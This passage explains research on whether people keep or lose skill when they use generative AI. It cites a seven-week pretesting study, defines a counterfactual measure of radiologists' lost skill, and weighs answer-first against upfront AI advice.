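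Even if a first attempt helps, the benefit may not last without further practice. In *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) had students attempt problems with an AI before a lesson and followed them for seven weeks. How much the students retained depended on how they practiced afterward. All of the students made a first attempt, so the study can't show how much the attempt itself contributed.

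Measuring lost skill requires more than a test before and after. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect on skill as:

effect on skill = quality of unaided decisions after repeated AI use − quality of the same people's unaided decisions had they never used the AI

A negative number means people have lost skill. Nobody can observe the second term directly, so a hospital needs a comparable group that keeps working without the AI to estimate it. The hospital can't use its own results from before the AI arrived, because its radiologists have since gained experience and its patients may have changed.

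Answer-first advice makes it much easier to measure how well radiologists do alone, since they record an unaided answer to every case. With upfront advice, the hospital would have to switch the AI off to find out. But radiologists' first answers would understate their skill if they read less carefully because they know the AI's answer is coming.
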